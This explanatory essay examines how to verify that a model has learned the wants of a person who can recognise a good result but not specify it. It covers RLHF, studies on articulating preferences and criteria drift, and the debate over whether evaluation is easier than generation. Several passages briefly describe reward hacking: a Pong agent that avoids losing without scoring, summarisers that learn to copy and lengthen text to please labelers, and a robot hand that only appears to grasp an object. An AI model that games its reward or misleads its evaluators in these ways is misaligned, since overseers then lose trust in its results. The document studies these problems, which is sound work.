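# Verifying That a Model Has Learned What a Person Wants When the Person Can Only Recognize It

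## What does it mean to want something you can recognize but not specify?

People can often recognize a good result without being able to say beforehand what would make it good. An editor, for example, may reject a paragraph that breaks no rule in the style guide. Developers can show people a model's outputs, record which ones they like, and train the model to produce more of that kind. Checking whether the training worked is then difficult, because there is no written standard to check against, only the people whose judgments were used in the training.

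The principal is the person whose wants the model is supposed to serve. The target is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A specification is a description of the target that someone else could apply without asking the principal. A recognition judgment is the principal's decision to accept or reject a concrete output, or to prefer one of two.

A simulated backflip is the classic case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a robot, needs a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behavior at each moment, which training tries to maximize. Nobody had one for backflips, and the team thought it unclear how to write one. Instead, a person watched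 pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. Hopper learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is a video because they had no score to report.

OpenAI's team did write a formula, in two hours, according to a footnote in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post about the same work. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows mostly with height. A robot trained on it does flip, but the team found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from comparisons. That makes sense, since the formula has no term for grace or even for the landing.

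In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain language and a description of the simulator, and GPT-4 wrote the reward code. Hopper, trained on that code, did a backflip in all 100 runs. The researchers counted the successes by watching the videos until they agreed. So the specification had become easy to get, but testing it still required a person to watch the result, as it had in 2017.

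Seeing an output can also lead people to state wants they hadn't mentioned. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot that lies down, and the robot lay the wrong way up. The user specified which side should face the ground only after watching it. This may be a small case of criteria drift, in which judging outputs changes a person's criteria, or the user may have thought the requirement too obvious to mention.

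### Producing, describing, recalling, recognizing

"Knowing what you want" can refer to at least four abilities, and a person may have one without the others. The first is producing a good result, which no one can do with Hopper because no human can move that body. The second is describing, in words or code, what makes a result good. The third is recalling the things one cares about without being prompted. The fourth is recognizing, which means telling a good result from a bad one when shown it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it.

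Philosophers have long noted that people can recognize things they cannot describe. Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit knowledge its name, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, though any description they give would fit millions of strangers. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes how British police had witnesses choose the closest matches from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, though the resulting composite was still only one clue among others. Recognition also depends on what a person is shown. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking.

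Polanyi accepted that some of this knowledge can eventually be put into words. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he argued that people can perform the skill before anyone has studied it, and that the acts a study identifies do not add up to the skill. The two-hour reward function fits this rather well, since it captured rotation and height but still missed something.

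People can recognize things they cannot recall. Twenty-five years after leaving school, people in an experiment by Bahrick and colleagues could not recall many of their classmates but recognized 90% of the pictures and names, according to Macmillan's *Studying Memory*, a psychology textbook chapter. *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* notes that lesion and brain-imaging research also separates the two abilities. In that paper's own experiment, participants recognized 90.6% of the pictures they had studied, but they also "recognized" about 10% of pictures they had not studied, so recognition is strong but fallible.

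Memory research is only a partial guide here, because researchers can check a remembered classmate against a yearbook but have no such record of what a person wants. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied wants more directly in *Generating Objectives*. They asked MBA students who were choosing a summer internship to spend a week thinking about what they wanted from it and then send in a list. A few days later, the students went through a master list of 29 possible objectives. The 28 who finished the study marked an average of 14.8 as important, of which 7.9 were missing from their own lists. On a nine-point importance scale, the objectives they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4 and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8.

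To check whether students would agree to any objective that sounded sensible, the researchers added a made-up one, mentoring other employees, to the rating stage. It scored 2.9, which rules out careless rating but doesn't quite rule out that the master list created some of the wants it seemed to uncover.

If the finding holds, though, it describes a milder problem than Polanyi's. A student who is reminded that she wants free time in the summer can say so at once. A checklist repairs that kind of gap, though it wouldn't let a witness describe a face. A simple prompt also helps to some extent. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people listed more objectives when they were given category names or warned that important objectives were missing.

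Software engineers encountered both problems with paying customers. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, Boehm (2000) recalled that the traditional practice was to settle the requirements before design or cost estimates, and to make them complete, consistent, traceable and testable. IKIWISI stands for "I'll know it when I see it", which Boehm wrote is the answer users generally give when asked what screen layout they want for a new system.

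Pressing people for a firm requirement can make things worse. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes a government information system from the early 1980s, built for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on user surveys, the customer and the contractor wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that meeting this limit took a custom design with more than 25 minicomputers, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two sides then built and tested a prototype, and found that a four-second response satisfied users 90% of the time. A four-second system cost $30 million. The one-second requirement was easy to check, but it misstated what users wanted.

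### How verdicts become training data

People who cannot put what they want into words can still point to examples of it. Polanyi observed that definitions of things in the world ultimately rest on pointing at instances, and that the learner has to infer the meaning from them. Training on recognition judgments is pointing on a large scale, with the meaning inferred statistically.

The usual form of the judgment is a pairwise comparison: here are two outputs, which is better? Christiano and colleagues chose this over marks out of ten because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. To turn comparisons into something a computer can maximize, they used a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each output a score, r, and ties the scores to choices:

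P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 2.5 and B's is 1.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

A neural network computes the scores from the output (for a clip, it adds up a score for each moment), and training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so less probable choices change the scores more. The finished network is a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs as the judges would, including outputs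 that no judge has seen.

Judges sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious, which the formula alone doesn't allow for. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A reward model trained this way ranks outputs but doesn't determine which are acceptable. A person comparing two terrible backflips still picks one, and the data look the same as if both had been excellent. Deciding whether a system is good enough therefore requires a standard from another source.

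Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the robot to act in ways that raise the predicted reward. The new behavior supplies new clips, people compare some of them, and the developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far. For the backflip, the team trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked the human to compare the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. The method is appealing because it takes little human time: Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, and no one had to watch more than a small fraction of it.

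*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same steps to summaries of English texts, because the quality of a summary is hard to quantify without human judges. Automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, had matched human judgments poorly. According to OpenAI's account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat one with 12 billion trained only to imitate written examples.

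### Three claims in "the model has learned what I want"

Suppose a woman looking for a flat marks 300 online listings yes or no, and a model trained on her answers correctly predicts her answer for 95% of new listings. The model has learned what she wants, in the sense that it can predict her answers.

Now she has the model search the whole city for the listing with the highest score. It returns a furniture showroom with huge windows, bare floorboards and no kitchen. She had always said yes to light and space, and there were no showrooms among the 300. The model could predict her answers on ordinary listings, but she didn't approve of the one it picked. She marks a few showrooms "no", the developers retrain the model, and the next five picks delight her. She rents one of the flats and discovers on the first Friday night that there is a club downstairs, which no photograph showed. The model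 had won her approval but not her informed approval, because she would not have approved the flat had she seen everything relevant.

It is possible to get a person's approval without being able to predict what they will approve. A letting agent who shows a client only one pleasant building may hear "yes" all week and understand nothing about the client's taste.

One experiment in the backflip paper resembles the showroom. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using a program in place of a human judge. As training went on, the agent's behavior moved away from anything in those comparisons, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, in rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over. A reward model's accuracy on one set of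 outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on the outputs that a search for high scores will find, so the team concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

Real cases like the nightclub are harder to interpret, partly because the "I" in "what I want" may be more than one person. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a language model trained on 60,000 human labels to summarize text. The company had asked its labelers only to make sure the summaries were accurate. They preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. The training worked if the labelers are the principal, but if OpenAI is, the outputs won approval from the wrong people. In the later summarization work, the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries of the greatest length allowed. The labelers' verdicts alone can't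 show whether they wanted length or mistook it for quality. The case is clearer when the judge has plainly missed something, as with a simulated robot hand, also from OpenAI's 2017 post, that only appeared to be grasping an object because of the camera's angle.

An output can also win informed approval without immediate approval. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, experts first thought it was a mistake, but judged it excellent after detailed analysis. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show how hard it can be to evaluate even a small output.

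Terry and colleagues also quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things one might align an AI system with, which includes both "revealed preferences" and "ideal preferences". Informed approval belongs with ideal preferences, roughly what a person would want if well informed and thinking clearly. It is usually what people mean when they say a model has learned what they want, and it is the hardest of the three to test. A tester can measure prediction by holding back some verdicts and comparing them with the model's guesses, and can measure approval by showing the principal a sample of outputs. To measure informed approval, the tester would need to know what counts as "everything relevant", and a principal who could not list what she wanted in a flat probably could not list everything she would need to see.

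## How much of what people want can they put into words?

The woman looking for a flat could have given the developers a list of criteria (light, space, a proper kitchen, a quiet street) instead of 300 verdicts. A researcher can measure how much such a list leaves out by training two models to predict verdicts. One is given only each listing's scores on the written criteria, and the other is also given the listing itself. If the second model is better at predicting verdicts that were not in the training data, the verdicts follow some pattern that the list doesn't capture. This advantage is called the articulability gap, and it is the part of people's shared judgments that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot.

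Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured the gap on 42 prediction tasks. Their dataset holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The researchers gathered decisions that people had already made, such as a conference accepting a paper, an editor putting a story on the homepage, or Reddit users upvoting a joke, rather than asking anyone for new judgments. Only 16 million of the 317 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

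### Programs, criteria and the texts themselves

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors. The first uses programs to check things a computer can settle by following fixed steps, such as whether a software patch breaks a test that used to pass. The second adds criteria written in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds" for stories, and a language model scores each text on each criterion. The third, the full model, gets the text as well as the scores and learns from the judgments whatever helps predict them. All three use the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to turn their inputs into a prediction.

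A careless list of criteria would produce a gap by itself, so the team searched hard for good ones. They used four automatic methods, one of which shows a language model some texts with their verdicts and asks it to propose criteria that would predict the verdicts. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. A language model then revised the wording of each criterion until revisions stopped helping.

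To estimate what the search had missed, they used capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count species. A biologist whose nets bring up almost nothing but familiar butterflies can infer that few species remain to be found. In the same way, a search that keeps proposing old criteria has probably found most of them. Let G be the improvement in prediction from the last round of searching, and let μ be the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. The estimated limit on what all the missing criteria could add is

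G × μ/(1 − μ)

If the last round improved the score by 0.01 and one proposal in five was new, the limit is 0.01 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.0025. The formula assumes that a search finds the more valuable criteria first, so the limit would be too low if every method had overlooked an important criterion. To check the formula, the team calculated the limit at 30 earlier points across seven of their searches, and in every case the later rounds added no more than the limit.

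The full model has the opposite problem, because it can predict verdicts for bad reasons. If horror prompts attract more first-person stories and more upvotes, a model could learn to favor the word "I" without learning anything about what readers like in a story. Spangher and colleagues looked for such spurious cues. They deleted some from the texts, and handled others by comparing only texts that shared the cue or by subtracting the cue's contribution from the model's score.

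### What "57%" means

The team scored every predictor by AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen text that people favored above a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since anyone can get 0.5 for free, only the part above it counts as knowledge of what people like:

articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5)/(AUC of the full model − 0.5)

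On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt, the criteria predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.665 and the full model with an AUC of 0.792. Given one popular and one less popular story, the criteria identify the popular one about two times in three, and the full model about four times in five. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, so the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%.

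Adding criteria beyond the 144 would hardly have helped, since going from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665 and the projected ceiling was 0.668. The spurious cues matter more, because accounting for 70 of them lowered the full model's AUC on this task by about 0.05. If the criteria still scored 0.665 after that adjustment, the articulated share would rise from 57% to about 69%. So 57% looks like a low estimate, though a gap remains either way.

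It is also a share of what the full model can predict, which is less than everything readers wanted. An AUC of 0.792 leaves much unexplained, and some of that could be taste no model has learned yet.

### Where criteria do well and badly

Across whole fields, written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. They accounted for the least in creative writing and academic peer review, where they missed 34–39%. On some individual tasks they missed much more than in the field overall, up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding.

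| Judgment | Articulated share |
|---|---|
| Editors' "best of" lists of fiction | No gap found |
| Upvotes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes on stories | 57% |

Criteria for humor, such as misdirection followed by a reveal, worked rather well. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs could predict only about a third of what these criteria could. A joke's mechanics are apparently easy to describe to a reader who knows the world but hard to check with code.

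People who ask mathematics questions want more from an answer than correctness, and they can put some of it into words. On a question-and-answer site, programs that checked for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

Judgments by crowds were the hardest to articulate, and picks by editors and prize juries were the easiest. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares and newcomers learn by taking part. Another possible explanation is that a crowd contains many tastes and no single list of criteria fits them all. The researchers tested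 a version of this by fitting separate criteria to recognizable subgroups in eight tasks, and the gap remained. That doesn't rule out differences between individuals within a subgroup as a cause.

To find what the criteria miss, two people compared texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not with texts where the gap was small. They most often pointed to clear writing, a twist, or novelty. All three can be put into words, but a grader can only judge whether a story is novel if they know what else the forum has been reading. The full model had trained on thousands of the forum's stories. Adding "novel" to a rubric may therefore work only for graders who read the forum regularly.

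The gap is too large to be explained by poorly worded criteria or by mistakes the language model made in applying them. The team estimated that better wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and an ideal grader at most 0.031.

### Choosing by written criteria

A gap in prediction matters more once someone uses the criteria to choose. Spangher and colleagues took sets of texts, such as answers to the same question, from which people had already picked a favorite. They then used the criteria and the full model separately to pick a text from each set. The full model's picks matched people's more often than the criteria's did in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two picks were different academic papers, the full model's was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For stories, the ratio was 1.5.

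They also tried this on 18 stories per prompt from three language models, plus some written by humans. On average, the full model's top-ranked story was at the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story was at only the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which got top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got zero for escalation and payoff and top marks for voice.

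The researchers conclude that selecting by written criteria loses the unstated part of people's preferences. The evidence from real choices supports this fairly well, but the evidence from machine-written stories is weaker because nobody asked readers which stories they preferred. As the researchers point out, some of the asymmetry also comes from the setup, since the full model can draw on the criteria's scores while the criteria leave out anything only the full model has learned. Nobody has yet trained a model on the two kinds of score to see how far its writing would drift.

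### Whose words and whose taste

Spangher and colleagues explicitly decline to call the gap a measurement of Polanyi's tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations, such as too few criteria or a weak grader, and what remains is something a model can learn from examples but that their criteria do not contain. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might write one that does better. On the other hand, the automatic search could use thousands of verdicts while composing its criteria, which is more help than most people have when they write down what they want. So the articulated share could be higher or lower than what people would manage themselves.

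The larger limitation for serving one person is that the dataset records the tastes of communities. If only one reader loves stories about lighthouses, her vote is noise in this dataset, but a model that writes stories for her needs to learn that taste. The researchers had judgments from identifiable individuals only for peer review, so they could not separate unstated tastes that people share from differences between people. Some labels are also loose proxies for preference. Citations measure attention, and a maintainer may reject good code because the timing is bad.

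### When grading changes the criteria

Researchers have studied what individuals can put into words by watching them try. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool the team had built for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's outputs. They called what they saw "criteria drift".

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to propose criteria in plain language, based on the developer's prompt. The developer then edits, deletes and adds criteria. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a language model that grades the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer looks at outputs one at a time and marks each good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks. It then reports how many of the bad outputs the chosen checks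 catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail. A developer can also choose to grade a few outputs before seeing any criteria.

The practitioners had to get a model to pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag from a tweet ("#Nike") while others dropped it ("Nike"), and had to decide whether dropping it was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria.

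Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Two participants graded first and found it useful, but this didn't solve the problem, because people who graded first kept refining their criteria and sometimes changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with previous grades. A model trained on those two grades would learn a rule that the person had begun to doubt.

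Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because participants were adapting them to the behavior of a particular model, and a new model or prompt could make them change again. They compare the situation to a court of law, where new cases keep testing old standards. Their study can't resolve the question, though, because participants had at most 40 minutes and most of them worked on a task the researchers had supplied. Someone who has never cared about names in tweets has few wants about them at the start, so part of the drift may have been people learning the task. The drift was in people's criteria, so it matters less that the models involved are long out of date (GPT-3.5 wrote the outputs).

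### Discovery, or an effect of what people saw?

Drift could mean that outputs remind people of things they wanted all along, or that people come to want whatever they happen to be looking at. The difference matters for testing because, in the second case, the model's outputs influence the criteria used to judge it.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, such as one for dietary advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing any answers. They then saw three answers from language models and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

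Experts could describe much of what they wanted before seeing anything. One dietitian required cereal recommendations to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fiber and protein. These are full specifications because anyone could apply them by reading a nutrition label.

Some of the criteria people added after seeing outputs seem to be discoveries of what they already wanted. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion forbidding both. She presumably already had her opinion of the paleo diet and hadn't thought to mention it. Other additions followed the outputs more closely. One answer opened by saying that a food was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say right away whether a food is ideal. None of the experts had a criterion about visual formatting before they saw neatly formatted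 answers. Afterwards, the dietitians averaged 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8.

Seeing an answer may also help people recognize what they already wanted. An expert asked about Crohn's disease thinks of medicine first, and may notice the value of a bulleted list only when one appears. But the language models also added criteria that described features of the answers in front of them. They presumably had no earlier wishes to recognize, so exposure alone can produce at least some of the convergence. Unlike the people, the models did not add criteria about what was missing or wrong.

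Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of the change in people's criteria was drift and how much was what they call overfitting, after the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training examples too closely. Their design couldn't separate the two because everyone working on a request saw the same three answers. A cleaner test would show different answers to different groups. If each group's new criteria matched its own examples, and people didn't care about the other group's criteria, that would suggest the criteria came mostly from the answers shown. If people readily adopted the other group's criteria, that would suggest the examples had helped them discover what they wanted, although they might also agree to a criterion just because it sounds sensible.

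Shankar and colleagues recommend tools that let people revise their criteria while they grade outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, and review outputs afterwards if there is time. An advantage of the second approach is that it records what experts wanted before the model could influence them, but without the later review it would have missed the paleo diet.

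### Wants that appear when people see examples

Psychologists and economists use the term "constructed preferences" for wants that people form while someone is asking about them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI shopping agents should expect such preferences, because customers can't answer questions about features they have never heard of. They use a scheme from economics to sort product features by what a buyer needs to form an opinion. A question is enough for a "search" feature such as price, but the buyer has to see examples of an "experience" feature and needs an explanation of a "credence" feature, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric.

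In a study of whether real people fit the scheme, 25 participants imagined buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Each participant got questions about ten features, including price, neckline and material. They could answer directly, ask for examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Those who asked for help got the question again after receiving it.

None of the 25 people answered all ten questions without asking for help. Eleven asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the other 14 asked for only one kind of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Different people had trouble with different features, and only gender fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of preferences that customers are unable to state.

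The counts show that people who couldn't or didn't answer a question will often answer it after some help, but not that their answers were good. Any text in the answer box counted as a preference, nobody bought a sweater, and no comparison group was asked the question twice without help. Some participants may have asked for pictures because they were on offer.

Saracay and colleagues also built simulated shoppers who follow the scheme, to estimate how much harder it is to find the right product when preferences are unformed. An older Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns of conversation and the shopper then chose from its suggestions, the pair got the right product 27.6% of the time. These results come from a simulation in which preferences never change once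 formed. Real shoppers may be harder to help, or may be happy with more than one product.

Two studies of software interfaces found something similar. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool that generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns these into sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Vividness". Sixteen people wrote down what they wanted to change in a draft before they saw the sliders. All 16 later agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt.

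"Formality" is an ordinary word, so most of these writers seem to have lacked a reminder rather than the vocabulary, like the students who left important objectives off their internship lists. One participant came closer to having a want they couldn't put into words. While trying to make a storm feel more uncomfortable, they found a slider labeled "Dissonance" and said they would not have known how to describe that. Still, people rated their success equally high with the sliders and with ordinary prompting (a median of 6 out of 7 for both). Recognizing new wants didn't leave them noticeably more satisfied with the result, though they found the work much less tiring with the sliders.

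Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, had an AI system generate small apps for planning, writing or learning, with marks on the screen wherever it had made a decision the user might want to change. Twelve people saw 330 marks and acted on 139. The participants rated the origins of 169 preferences and attributed 63% to seeing the mark rather than to something already on their mind. These reports need some caution, since people can be wrong about where their choices came from and even defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it". It is hard to say whether the marks uncovered a want in that person or created one.

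Seeing an output can also keep a want from forming. In an earlier study by the same team, ten people shown finished apps came up with 332 changes when the researchers prompted them. Several said the polished look had discouraged them from thinking of changes on their own, and one said that after seeing the finished version, "nothing better comes to mind". A person who approves the only version they have seen may likewise not have thought of changes they would want.

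## Is judging a result easier than producing it?

Using a person's verdicts as the standard makes sense only if the person can judge results well, including results they could not have produced. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the backflip paper, think people usually can, and Leike's slogan is that "evaluation is easier than generation". Both want humans to check the work while AI systems do much of the research on alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people want. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the slogan is appealing because of problems that people chose for being easy to check.

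### Why judging looks easier

The intuition that judging a result is easier than producing it comes partly from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example. Checking a completed grid means looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, columns and boxes, but filling in the grid can mean trying many candidates. P is the class of those problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them easy to check and hard to solve, but nobody has proved it.

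Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives everyday examples of judging being easier than producing. Football fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews together take about 12. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

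That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that reviewers can judge whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of food supplements can't find out what is in a pill without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their labels list. If a reviewer suspects that code has been sabotaged and can't safely run it, Leike thinks rewriting the program might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

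### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth notes that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P is smaller than NP means only that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

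He then turns to shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using things around his house as examples, such as the keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. If he researched any one of them in depth, he writes, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Typical examples are badly positioned desks and screens, which make people tilt their heads without thinking about it. Hours later, their necks hurt for no obvious reason. Buyers who don't notice a flaw don't choose a different product because of it, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it.

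Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate work to AI, and that they will get work that passes the checks they know to make but has flaws they don't know to look for. Even if most properties are easy to check, this matters if a single hard-to-check property is one the work is useless or dangerous without.

There is little evidence for the shopping claim. Wentworth gives no count of flawed products, and he concedes that a real test would take a lot of work because someone would have to investigate many things. One reader of his post had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features when learning more about popular products.

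### Asking for a clearer case

Christiano thinks the intuition that judging is easier than producing comes more from everyday experience than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit. Wentworth objected that reviewers seem competent only because they are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would agree to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty.

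His main reply is that a judge doesn't have to decide the hard cases. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Deciding whether it qualifies would take precise instruments and a philosophical view about what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile. Someone who can't tell whether a program stops can likewise send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Many websites apply the same idea when they let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the code web pages are made of, because it is hard to be sure that a piece of HTML is harmless.

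This strategy leads to some false rejections, which are tolerable when another attempt takes little effort. But it only works when judges know they are unsure. If they are confident and wrong, they accept a bad output. Wentworth worries that a producer working hard to win approval will tend to find those cases.

Christiano is less worried, because a flaw that is hard to find may be easy to confirm once someone points it out. He looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. This is a good reason to give judges help, but we learn less from it about how far to trust them without help.

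Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that he was attacking the wrong claim. Buyers may well miss flaws in a refrigerator, but noticing them is still easier than building a better refrigerator. This is a fair defense of delegation, since buying an imperfect refrigerator is better than having to make one. It is less helpful for testing whether a model has learned what the principal wants, because that requires the principal's verdicts to be accurate, however hard the output would have been to produce.

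### What is missing when choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth also used the refrigerator to argue that most real problems are outside NP. He said he could not write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, judged by his own long-term values, would pass. He added that even a perfect simulation of him wouldn't provide the test, because what he says he values and what he chooses both differ from those long-term values.

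P and NP are a poor guide to wants that people can only recognize because, as a reader pointed out, complexity theory studies a different difficulty. Counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle may take far too long, but the method is easy to describe: try every combination and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the refrigerator. If the buyer could write a formula that scored refrigerators by his values, a computer could score every model on the market and pick the best one. He lacks that specification, and a faster computer would not give him one.

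### Three kinds of property

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides thinking of different properties. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI system to build an online booking page.

Some of what she wants is visible in the output. Within a few minutes she can tell whether the page suits the restaurant, whether the text is readable, and whether a trial booking goes through. She could not have written the page herself, so judging these things is much easier than producing them. If the colors look wrong, she can ask for another version and look again. Leike's examples of football matches and smartphones are mostly of this kind.

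She also wants fewer empty tables, which she can judge only after the page has been in use. The page asks guests for a deposit, which may discourage no-shows or may drive away regulars who used to phone. She can't tell which by looking at the page, and she would have the same problem with any other version. She needs weeks of bookings, and even then a bad month may be due to the weather. Wentworth's sore neck and the nightclub under the rented flat are the same kind of case. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test even though proposing it takes a moment.

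Finally, she needs the page to have no hidden fault that would let a stranger read her guests' phone numbers. This must hold for anything anyone might type into the page, including things only a thief would think of. If a security expert demonstrates a break-in, she can recognize the problem immediately. But no number of failed attempts would prove the page safe, because the expert may have missed a fault. Christiano's advice helps somewhat, since she could ask for a page that never collects phone numbers. The page could still have other hidden faults, such as giving two guests the same table when they press the button at the same instant.

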